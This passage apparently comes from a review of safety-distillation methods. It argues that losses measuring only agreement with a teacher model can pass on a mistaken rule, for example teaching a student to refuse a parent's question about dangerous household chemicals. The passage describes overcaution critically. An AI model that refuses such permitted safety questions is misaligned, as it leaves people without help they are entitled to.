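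None of these papers tests a deliberately mistaken instruction, but their losses measure only agreement with the teacher and so would not distinguish a mistaken rule from a sound one. OPSA's ban on safer alternatives may itself be a mistake for some requests. If a parent's question about dangerous household chemicals is labelled harmful, the student learns to give a short refusal instead of safety advice. ThinkSafe's filter would not catch this, because it counts a needless refusal as safe. A separate reward for helpfulness, which one version of Wen and colleagues' method includes, could counteract the error. Without one, deleting the instruction from the prompt after training would not remove the mistake, because the behaviour is now in the weights.
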